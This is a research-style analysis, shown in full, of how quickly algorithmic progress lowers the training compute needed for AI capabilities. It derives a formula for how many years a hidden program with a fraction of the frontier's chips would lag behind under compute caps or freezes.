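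Even the median is less well supported than it seems. Four of Scher's 12 lines start with GPT-4, because his data has no weaker models from before it. GPT-4 probably used more compute than anyone needed to score 5 or 10 on the index, which makes the lines for low scores too steep. The lines for higher scores mostly cover less than a year. Only three lines cover more than two years, and they fall 9-fold, 11-fold and 16-fold a year. These three are probably the most relevant to lags of several years, and their rates are closer to Ho's guess of 10-fold than to Scher's 60-fold.

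### Training for the test

Developers know which tests people will use to judge their models, and can train for those tests. Test questions also leak into training data over time. If newer models have improved more on tests than on real work, the measured catch-up rate is too high.

The 2025 study looked for this effect by comparing 9 tests that developers optimise for with 10 others, all from 2024 or later. It counted a test as optimised for if a major company had ever reported a score on it. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the tests that companies report, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Random divisions of the tests often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

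With the study's average k, 0.12 units is equivalent to about a doubling of training compute. If the newest models had this whole advantage and models from two years earlier had none of it, a measured rate of 10-fold a year would really be about sevenfold, which is still rapid. But the study's way of sorting tests is crude, and it would miss any gap between tests in general and useful work. Ho thinks the problem should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

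### Reasoning models cost more to run

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This raises its scores without a correspondingly large increase in training compute, but each answer takes more compute to produce. A graph of training compute against test scores shows the higher scores but not the extra compute per answer. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest level of effort, so his lines include this effect in full. Of the two Alibaba models, the newer one took a tenth of the compute to train but cost more to run on the tests because it wrote so many more tokens.

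Scher does not think this matters much for dangerous capabilities. He points to an experiment in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that an attacker would not be put off if that cost were several times higher. This is convincing for a program that wants to do a few harmful things, but less so for one that wants to run thousands of AI agents as researchers or engineers, because those agents would compete with training for the same hidden chips. The extra compute needed to run the model would then offset part of the fall in training compute.

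Most of the estimates also undercount training compute, because companies rarely say how much they use for post-training. Scher guesses that it was less than 10 percent of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in his data, in which case leaving it out makes little difference. But he notes that Grok 4 used a lot, and if other developers do the same, estimates that count only pre-training will understate the compute that newer models need.

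### A forecast that came due in September 2026

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, discussed these problems with Scher. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025 that scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each predicted the least training compute that any model scoring 65 would have used by 29 September 2026.

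| | Central prediction | Implied fall in a year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published the answer. It would be hard to work out, because it depends on the training compute of small models, which their developers may not disclose. The index would also have to include the same tests as in 2025, and Scher did not expect it to.

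The predictions are still informative because they are so close. Shah was the more sceptical of the two, but even the slow end of his interval is almost a fourfold fall, faster than the traditional threefold. He added that the test would probably overstate what he considers real catch-up progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests and to use long reasoning. His estimate of the underlying rate was therefore below 13-fold.

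### The price of using a model

Some of the most striking figures on the falling cost of AI are for the price of using a finished model, not the compute needed to train one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

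Prices fall for reasons that would not help a hidden program, so the 13-fold figure does not confirm that training compute falls about 10-fold a year. Chips get cheaper, competition reduces profit margins, and companies may sell below cost to win customers. Developers can also train a small model for longer than would otherwise be sensible, to reduce the compute needed for each answer. The price per answer then falls while training compute rises.

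In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. Using test results and historical prices from April 2024 onwards, they found that the price of a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year among the models with the best performance for their price. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose prices stay near the cost of computing because anyone can download and run them and so compete to offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline, about threefold a year, is an estimate of how fast the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls.

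A threefold fall in the compute needed to run a model could be consistent with a faster fall in the compute needed to train one. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, which is roughly proportional to the square root of its training compute. If a developer followed this rule and matched an old model with a third of the parameters, it would need only a ninth of the training compute. This is close to Ho's 10-fold figure, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because developers often depart from the rule and reasoning models change the number of tokens per answer.

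For a hidden program, training efficiency determines when it can build a given model, and the efficiency of use determines how many copies it can run on its chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast the efficiency of use improves, as an input to a model of AI systems doing AI research with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli pooled the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues with three estimates for training and got an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. In his simulations, this rate accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether such research would keep accelerating, more than all the other inputs together.

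Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest at first. The price of a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. Such a premium is unrelated to training compute, but training compute could plausibly follow a similar pattern, because developers may remove the most obvious waste in the first few months. If it does, rates measured over a few months in 2025 would overstate how much the compute needed for a capability falls by the time a program several years behind tries to reproduce it.

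## Do efficiency gains reach a program with little compute?

In most of the equations behind these rates, a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Ho and colleagues assumed this in 2025 because they had too little data to test it, but they noted that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, a hidden program would gain less from a new method than open developers with more chips would. The most important improvement of the past decade probably did save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs. But the evidence for this comes from tiny training runs. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do runs hundreds of millions of times larger, so it would probably still get much of the benefit.

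### Two lines with different slopes

On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right means ten times more compute, a training method appears as a rising line. A better method reaches the same capability with less compute, so its line lies further to the left, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the saving. The saving is the same at every scale if the lines are parallel, and it grows with compute if the better method's line is steeper.

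Suppose two methods both score 40 on a capability scale with 10^20 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 20 with the new one.

| Compute | Old method's score | New method's score | Compute the old method needs to match the new one | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 40 | 40 | 10^20 | None |
| 10^22 | 60 | 80 | 10^24 | 100-fold |
| 10^24 | 80 | 120 | 10^28 | 10,000-fold |

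If a hidden program has 10^22 FLOP and the open frontier has 10^24, the new method raises the hidden program from 60 points to 80, where the frontier was before. But the frontier rises to 120, so the gap doubles from 20 points to 40. A scale-dependent improvement can therefore help a hidden program reach a particular dangerous capability sooner and still leave it further behind the frontier.

### Transformers and LSTMs

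Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that this happens in practice. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models had found for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, which means replacing one part of a modern model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. Their model was a very small Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the parts made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it by less than 5 percent. The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes would have improved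 efficiency about 3.5-fold if their separate gains multiplied, but together they improved it only 1.3-fold. Even with estimates from other papers, the team could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain.

They found most of the rest when they compared designs across scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP per run. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from each run's loss. The remaining loss fell as C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute.

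To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, so the Transformer's saving grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the saving by about 2.4. The saving was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. At the scale of the first Transformers in 2017, the extrapolated saving is about 91-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other improvement that depends strongly on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any additional compute for more parameters and much less of it for more data. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Following the old advice reduced efficiency by almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP, but by Gundlach and colleagues' formula it reduced efficiency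 by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Small developers therefore had little to gain from the correction.

### Why the totals differ

People quote very different totals from this work, mostly because the totals apply to different amounts of compute.

| Total gain in efficiency | Period | Compute at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 155-fold | 2017–2025 | 10^18 FLOP |
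| 3,360-fold (revised paper) | 2012–2023 | About 10^22 FLOP |
| 6,930-fold (earlier version) | 2012–2023 | About 10^22 FLOP |
| 21,400-fold (earlier version) | 2017–2025 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |

Epoch AI's figure of over 20,000-fold is the last of these. It is three times the 6,930 because it is for the same methods applied to larger runs. The difference between 3,360 and 6,930 comes from revision and is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, could put the 3,360 anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

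The 155-fold figure appears in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is the gain for a developer who had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. A 21,400-fold gain in eight years means that efficiency doubled about every 7 months, or grew 3.5-fold a year. A 155-fold gain over the same period means that it doubled about every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year.

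Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which can only happen once. The study's other improvements together give about a 2.7-fold gain at that scale, or 13 percent a year.

Researchers can also measure efficiency gains when nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using one modern design to train ever larger models, its efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by 63 percent a year. A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips would get none of this apparent progress.

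This is a reason to distrust equations that assume a constant saving, such as the one behind the threefold estimate. It matters much less for the lines Scher drew through models of equal capability. If the algorithms don't change, neither does the least compute needed to reach a given capability, so the line is flat.

### How much can such small experiments show?

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100. Their results have to be extrapolated from 10^18 FLOP to 10^23, and the LSTM runs stopped at even less compute. Nobody has trained a good LSTM at 10^23 FLOP to check. Better settings might also make LSTMs scale better, since researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Earlier studies differ on whether a change of design alters the slope. One on speech recognition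 found a steeper slope for Transformers, but another that compared Transformers with partly LSTM-based designs found little difference.

Anson Ho, whose 2024 estimate the study was meant to explain, thinks the study strengthens the case for scale dependence quite a bit but doesn't settle it. He points out that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 even though training compute didn't grow much, and scale-dependent methods alone would not explain that.

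Research on mixture-of-experts models suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much efficiency gains depend on scale. These models contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat their advantage over ordinary models as a constant factor of two. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage grows with compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they predicted that a good design would be more than seven times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token, and it matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters. That run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the prediction held at about 17 times the compute of the largest original run.

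The size of the effect is very uncertain. At 10^20 FLOP, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) estimates a 20-fold saving in compute, while *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of 40 percent less compute, a 1.7-fold saving. The higher estimate rises to just over 40-fold at 10^25 FLOP. On this estimate the saving depends only weakly on scale, and a developer with 100 times the compute would get a saving only about a third larger.

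The study also leaves out post-training, where the evidence is thinner. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which developers reinforce successful attempts. If a model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, and small models trained this way stop improving far earlier than large ones. Forethought therefore thinks it rather likely that these methods depend strongly on scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence. Reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could train models larger than GPT-4, so a minimum model size would not stop it from using these methods.

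### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better training data accounts for a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's training data, which includes a lot of artificial text written to teach the skills that tests measure. He argues from experience in the field and offers little detailed evidence.

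Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP using combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At that scale, moving from the oldest dataset to the newest improved efficiency 12-fold, and doing the same with the recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together, the two improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

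These gains may be smaller for large models, which would favour a hidden program. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with and without the filters developers use to remove poor text. Filtering helped when there was little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough, because they could learn something even from poor text.

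Mohri and colleagues predict that filtering a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl could stop helping at about 10^30 FLOP. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly 800 years to do that much computation, so it could keep benefiting from better filters long after they had stopped helping open developers.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, requires someone to train the larger model first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took 3 percent of the training compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation does not take a developer beyond the capabilities of the larger model. A hidden program would need access to a frontier model, or a large model of its own, to use distillation.

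### Byrnes's account of where progress comes from

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that single figures for algorithmic progress combine too many different things. He divides this progress into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). The last column of the table shows how each applies to a hidden program.

| Category | Byrnes's estimate | Value to a program with few, ageing chips |
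|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms | The Transformer, then probably less than 10-fold since 2018 | High, if it learns of them |
| Methods for handling longer texts | Very important, but he has no number | High, though memory may limit it |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Large at first, with a ceiling | Must be redone for its own chips |
| Data | Important, but he has no number for training | Depends on access to data and stronger models |
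| New kinds of training and tools | Hard to express as efficiency | High, if its models are large enough |

A gain of less than 10-fold since 2018 is at most about 30 percent a year, far below the usual estimates. Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and 8-fold from data. He made these numbers up to test whether his account was plausible, so they are weak evidence for the split. If they are roughly right, a program with a fixed stock of chips would miss only the 6-fold gain from hardware. Its efficiency would have improved about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

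Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and several readers disagreed with him. One listed about 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the reader thought gave about a twofold gain by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that these were outside its scope because it covered progress only up to mid-2023. After reading the replies, Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

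The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two later families of models on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included 20 times as much text from books. The effects of data and algorithms are hard to separate when companies change both at once. Another reader objected that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. That way of counting is more useful to a government worried about a hidden program, because the government cares about what the program could do with its chips.

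Other evidence from small models suggests moderately fast progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Patel and Han found 1.57-fold a year, and Forethought's figure for 10^18 FLOP comes to 1.9-fold. Efficiency gains do reach developers with very little compute, but more slowly than the headline rates of threefold to 10-fold a year.

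### What would a program with 100,000 chips miss?

A hidden program of this size could do a 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, which is more than 1,000 times the largest scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Transformers, the Chinchilla correction, mixture-of-experts and reasoning training all work well at such scales. The 155-fold figure is for a developer limited to 10^18 FLOP, so it doesn't apply to this program.

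There is also direct evidence of fast progress at scales between the two. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell 50-fold, from about 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21. At the frontier, however, greater compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Better methods helped small models match old results much more than they advanced the best models. Some of the small models probably learned from larger ones, so a program without access to larger models might not do as well.

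How much a hidden program gains from a future method depends on where the old and new lines cross. Suppose someone invents a method whose advantage grows as steeply with compute as the Transformer's did, and the frontier has 10^28 FLOP while the hidden program has 10^26. If the lines cross at 10^20 FLOP, the hidden program's efficiency still improves about 200-fold, compared with about 1,300-fold for the frontier. If they cross at 10^26 FLOP, the hidden program gains nothing and the frontier's efficiency improves 6-fold.

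The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied all began to help at far less than 10^26 FLOP, but future ones may not. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new improvements possible, and that large experiments make them easier to notice. For example, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is now so large that researchers would notice it even with a badly built Transformer. If Forethought is right, open developers who keep adding chips will keep finding methods that a hidden program can't use.

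However, a hidden program might find methods that work well at small scale. It would have reason to look for them, whereas developers have had rapidly growing compute for more than a decade and so have looked for methods that work well at large scale. A smaller program might also use ideas that open developers discard. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones.

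Nobody has measured what share of progress will appear only above 10^26 FLOP, but we can calculate the effect of different shares. Suppose compute requirements fall 10-fold a year for open developers. If a quarter of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from methods that pay off only above the hidden program's scale, the program's requirements would fall 5.6-fold a year. If half did, they would fall 3.2-fold. Half is probably too pessimistic for a program with a hundredth of the frontier's compute, because most past improvements have worked across much more than a hundredfold range of scales. It becomes more plausible as the frontier's compute grows to thousands of times the program's.

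## How many years behind would a hidden program be?

Suppose a hidden program had a hundredth of the open frontier's compute, and an agreement stopped the frontier's compute from growing. The program would probably be two to four years behind, plus however long new methods took to reach it. If the frontier kept adding compute, the lag would grow by three to seven months every year. If open developers stopped altogether, the program would catch up in the same two to four years and then move ahead.

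We calculated these figures ourselves, using a short formula with four inputs. All four are rough, but the formula is still useful because it shows which ones are worth arguing about.

### Deriving the formula

The hidden program has a fixed amount of compute, H. When the agreement begins, the frontier has R times as much, and it multiplies its compute by c every year. Algorithms get more efficient by a factor of a every year for both sides, but each improvement reaches the hidden program d years late (the diffusion delay).

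If we set the efficiency of the frontier's algorithms at the start to 1, the two sides' effective compute after t years is

Frontier: R × H × c^t × a^t

Hidden program: H × a^(t − d)

With c = 5 and a = 3, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the hidden program's grows threefold.

Now assume that equal effective compute produces equal capability. If the hidden program is L years behind at time t, its effective compute equals what the frontier had L years earlier:

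H × a^(t − d) = R × H × (c × a)^(t − L)

H cancels, so only the ratio between the two sides matters and not the absolute size of either. Taking natural logarithms, written ln, turns the multiplications into additions:

(t − d) ln a = ln R + (t − L)(ln c + ln a)

Solving for L gives the lag:

**L = (ln R + t ln c + d ln a) / (ln c + ln a)**

The numerator is how far the hidden program trails the frontier in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. The denominator is how fast the frontier moves along that scale. Dividing that distance by that speed gives the lag in years.

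*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest published model to the formula above. It compares frontier AI models, whose developers spend exponentially more on compute over time, with "meek" models trained on a constant budget. Both kinds benefit from better algorithms and better chips. The formula leaves out better chips, since a hidden program probably couldn't buy them, and adds a diffusion delay.

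### If the frontier keeps adding compute

Take R = 100, which is between the ratios of 67 and 200 for the two hidden stocks in Plan A, and assume for now that improvements reach the hidden program at once. A reasonable value for c is either 5, the yearly growth factor that Epoch AI finds for frontier training compute, or 2.5, the yearly growth factor for the computing power of chips sold. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because developers also train for longer and put a larger share of their chips into one run. They can't do so forever, so 2.5 is probably the safer value for a ten-year projection.

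For a, threefold is the traditional estimate, and 10-fold is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Frontier compute growth (c) | Algorithmic progress (a) | Lag at the start | Growth in the lag per year | Lag after 5 years | Lag after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1.7 years | 0.59 years | 4.7 years | 7.6 years |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 years | 0.41 years | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
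| 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 years | 0.45 years | 4.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2.5 | 10 | 1.4 years | 0.28 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |

The lag grows in every row, but by less than one year per calendar year, because the hidden program still advances. In the top row, the program makes 0.41 years' worth of frontier progress each calendar year. Faster algorithmic progress brings the program's pace closer to the frontier's, but never equal to it as long as the frontier is also adding chips.

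The starting lags are easy to misread. The 1.7 years in the top row means that, on the day the agreement begins, the hidden program can do what the frontier could do 1.7 years before. (This assumes that the frontier had been growing at the same rates before the agreement.) It does not mean that the program will have today's frontier capability in 1.7 years. To find that date, count from the day the frontier reaches a capability. If the frontier reaches it s years after the agreement begins, the same equation gives the hidden program's lag as

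**L = d + (ln R + s ln c) / ln a**

With R = 100, c = 5 and a = 3, the program takes 4.2 years to match what the frontier can do on the first day. It takes 5.7 years to match what the frontier reaches after one year, and 8.6 years to match what the frontier reaches after three.

For the capability that the frontier already has on the first day, s is zero, so c has no effect. The hidden program reaches that level after 4.2 years whether the frontier's compute keeps growing, slows down or stops. The five-year lags in the table are nearly the same for c = 5 and c = 2.5 because the hidden program has only recently passed that level by then. The growth of the frontier's compute matters much only for capabilities that nobody had when the agreement began.

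A one-year diffusion delay makes every capability arrive one year later, but it adds only about five months to the lag in the top row at any given moment. The delay leaves the program's algorithms a third as efficient as they would otherwise be, and at 15-fold growth a year, the frontier's effective compute triples in about five months.

### If an agreement caps the frontier's compute

Now suppose that the frontier's compute stops growing, while open developers keep improving algorithms and the improvements keep reaching the hidden program. Then c = 1 and ln c = 0, and both versions of the formula reduce to

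**L = d + ln R / ln a**

The right-hand side does not depend on time, so the lag stays constant. This is because the hidden program and the frontier gain effective compute at the same rate. The table leaves out the diffusion delay, which has to be added to every figure.

| Algorithmic progress (a) | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold a year | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 9.3 years |
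| 3-fold a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |

A ratio of 10 is roughly that of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 to a hidden program of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio of 400 is an upper figure because it compares all the chips in the Plan A branch, including those that serve users, with a hidden program of 500,000. The 1.9-fold rate comes from very small training runs and is probably too slow for a program of this size, but the table includes it because a hidden program might not receive everything that open developers discover.

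Counting doublings gives the same result. A hundredfold ratio is about 6.6 doublings, and the program makes up one doubling each time the compute needed for a capability halves. At the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found, the lag is 4.4 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, which would mean a halving every 6 months and a lag of 3.3 years.

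With R = 100 and a = 3, the lag would be 1.7 years when the cap took effect. It would start that low because the frontier had been moving fast until then, so the hidden program would be at a level the frontier had passed only recently. The lag would grow to 4.2 years by the time the program reached the level the frontier was at when the cap began, and then stay constant. People who watched only the first few years might conclude that it would keep growing.

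Denying the program new chips also slows it down. If it could spend a fixed budget on the newest chips for every training run, as the meek developers in Fogelson and colleagues' model can, its effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, assuming performance per dollar kept rising 49 percent a year. It would then match the frontier's starting level in 3.1 years instead of 4.2.

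### If the open frontier stops advancing

In the third case, open developers stop at the capability they have when the agreement begins, but the hidden program still gets better algorithms, either from outside or from its own staff. It reaches that fixed capability after d + ln R / ln a years, the same expression as before, so the table above also gives the time to catch up.

An initial lag of a few years remains stable under a cap, but under a freeze the hidden program catches up with the frontier and then overtakes it. With R = 100, a = 3 and no diffusion delay, the program draws level after 4.2 years, and after six it has seven times the frontier's effective compute. With a = 10, it draws level after two years and has 100 times the frontier's effective compute after four.

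In this case *a* would probably be lower, because open developers would no longer find new methods for the program to copy. The times in the table are therefore closer to the shortest plausible ones.

The formula also covers capabilities beyond the starting frontier. If a capability needs M times the frontier's effective compute at the start, the hidden program reaches it after

**T = d + ln(R × M) / ln a**

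Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a program hiding 1.5 percent of the world's compute to need more than a decade to undergo an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. If half of the declared chips do research, the frontier has about 33 times the program's research compute (R = 33). If algorithms improve threefold a year, the program would match the starting frontier in 3.2 years. It would take a full decade to reach an intelligence explosion if that required 1,800 times the frontier's starting effective compute (M = 1,800). At 1.9-fold a year, a decade would correspond to M = 19. The estimate is plausible if an intelligence explosion takes far more effective compute than the frontier has at the start, or if the program receives few new algorithms. Under Plan A it would receive fewer, since the plan favours progress through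 chips over methods that can leak. At 10-fold a year, however, M would have to be about 300 million, which is hard to believe.

### Years behind and how much less capable

The lag can grow while the difference in capability stays the same. With R = 100 and a = 3, the frontier has 100 times the hidden program's effective compute on the first day and still has 100 times as much after years under a cap. But the lag grows from 1.7 years to 4.2, because a capped frontier takes longer to increase its effective compute 100-fold.

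According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a 1.7-year lag is almost three doublings, so the frontier's systems could do tasks about seven and a half times as long as the hidden program's systems could. If task length depends on effective compute, it would double only about every 17 months under a cap, and a 4.2-year lag would again be about three doublings.

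If instead the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, the compute ratio would pass 300,000 after five years. The lag would be 4.7 years, or eight doublings. The frontier's systems could then do a job that takes a person 250 hours, while the hidden program's could manage about one hour. This extends a short trend a long way, but it shows that two scenarios whose lags differ by half a year can have very different gaps in capability.

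By contrast, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of developer eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, provided that both keep gaining effective compute exponentially. Once the frontier's score is close to 100 percent, it can barely rise further. Their example is chess. A grandmaster's defeat by a computer was once astonishing, but now a cheap phone can beat any human player, so more computing power no longer affects who wins against people. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Task length grows much faster than that, so the frontier keeps its advantage there.

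Loss has a lower limit, so the two sides must eventually converge on it, but this can take a long time. If we put R = 100, c = 5 and a = 3 into the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, with its exponent of 0.050, the gap in loss widens for about eight years before it starts to narrow, and it takes about 27 years to return to its original size. An agreement could easily end before the gap starts to narrow.

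For measures with an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling." They think this applies to some dangerous capabilities, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. For those capabilities, the date T matters more than the lag.

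### Which input changes the answer most

The next table shows the lag for a capability that the frontier reaches three years after the agreement begins. The baseline is R = 100, a = 3 and no diffusion delay, and the table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range | Lag if frontier compute is capped | Lag if frontier compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting values | 4.2 years | 8.6 years |
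| Algorithmic progress (a) | 10 down to 1.9 | 2.0 to 7.2 years | 4.1 to 14.7 years |
| Compute ratio (R) | 10 to 400 | 2.1 to 5.5 years | 6.5 to 9.8 years |
| Diffusion delay (d) | 0 to 2 years | 4.2 to 6.2 years | 8.6 to 10.6 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress changes the answer most in both columns. The growth of the frontier's compute has the second-largest effect, with a difference of 4.4 years between a cap and fivefold growth at the starting values.

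The lag depends weakly on the number of hidden chips, because R enters the formula only through its logarithm. If inspectors missed twice as many chips as they thought, the lag under a cap would shrink by 7.6 months at a = 3 and by 3.6 months at a = 10. At a = 3, the program would need 11 times as many chips to shorten the lag from 4.2 years to two by adding chips alone. Counting chips still matters, because the ratio reaches 100 only if inspectors find nearly all of them. Once they have, a better estimate of a can change the estimated lag by years, compared with months for a better estimate of the remaining chips.

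Slow rates of progress also deserve more attention than very fast ones. Ho's 80 percent interval for *a* runs from 2 to 50, so at *R* = 100 the lag under a cap could be anywhere from 6.6 years down to 1.2. Most of that range comes from the low end of *a*. Moving from 10-fold to the 60-fold rate that Scher proposed for MIRI shortens the lag by less than a year, from 2.0 years to 1.1, while moving from threefold to 1.9-fold adds three years. A government deciding how much time it has can therefore largely ignore the dispute between 16-fold and 60-fold, and would gain more from knowing whether a secretive program with few chips can achieve even threefold progress.

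### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores scale dependence. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If the hidden program were at the lower scale and the frontier at the higher one, this design alone would have the same effect as multiplying R by 3.6. At a = 3, that would add 1.2 years to the lag under a cap.

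If this kept happening, the lag would grow instead of staying constant. Suppose a quarter of the frontier's progress, on a logarithmic scale, never reached the hidden program. The lag under a cap would then grow by a quarter of a year every year. With R = 100 and a = 10, after a decade it would be about 4.5 years instead of two years. A quarter may be too high when the frontier's compute is capped, because the gap between the two sides' scales would stop growing.

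A cap could also lower a for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress may have been a by-product of growing compute, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute for experiments may also slow progress. A rate measured while compute was growing fivefold a year may therefore not hold under a cap. If a cap reduced a from 10 to 3, the lag at R = 100 would double from about two years to about four.

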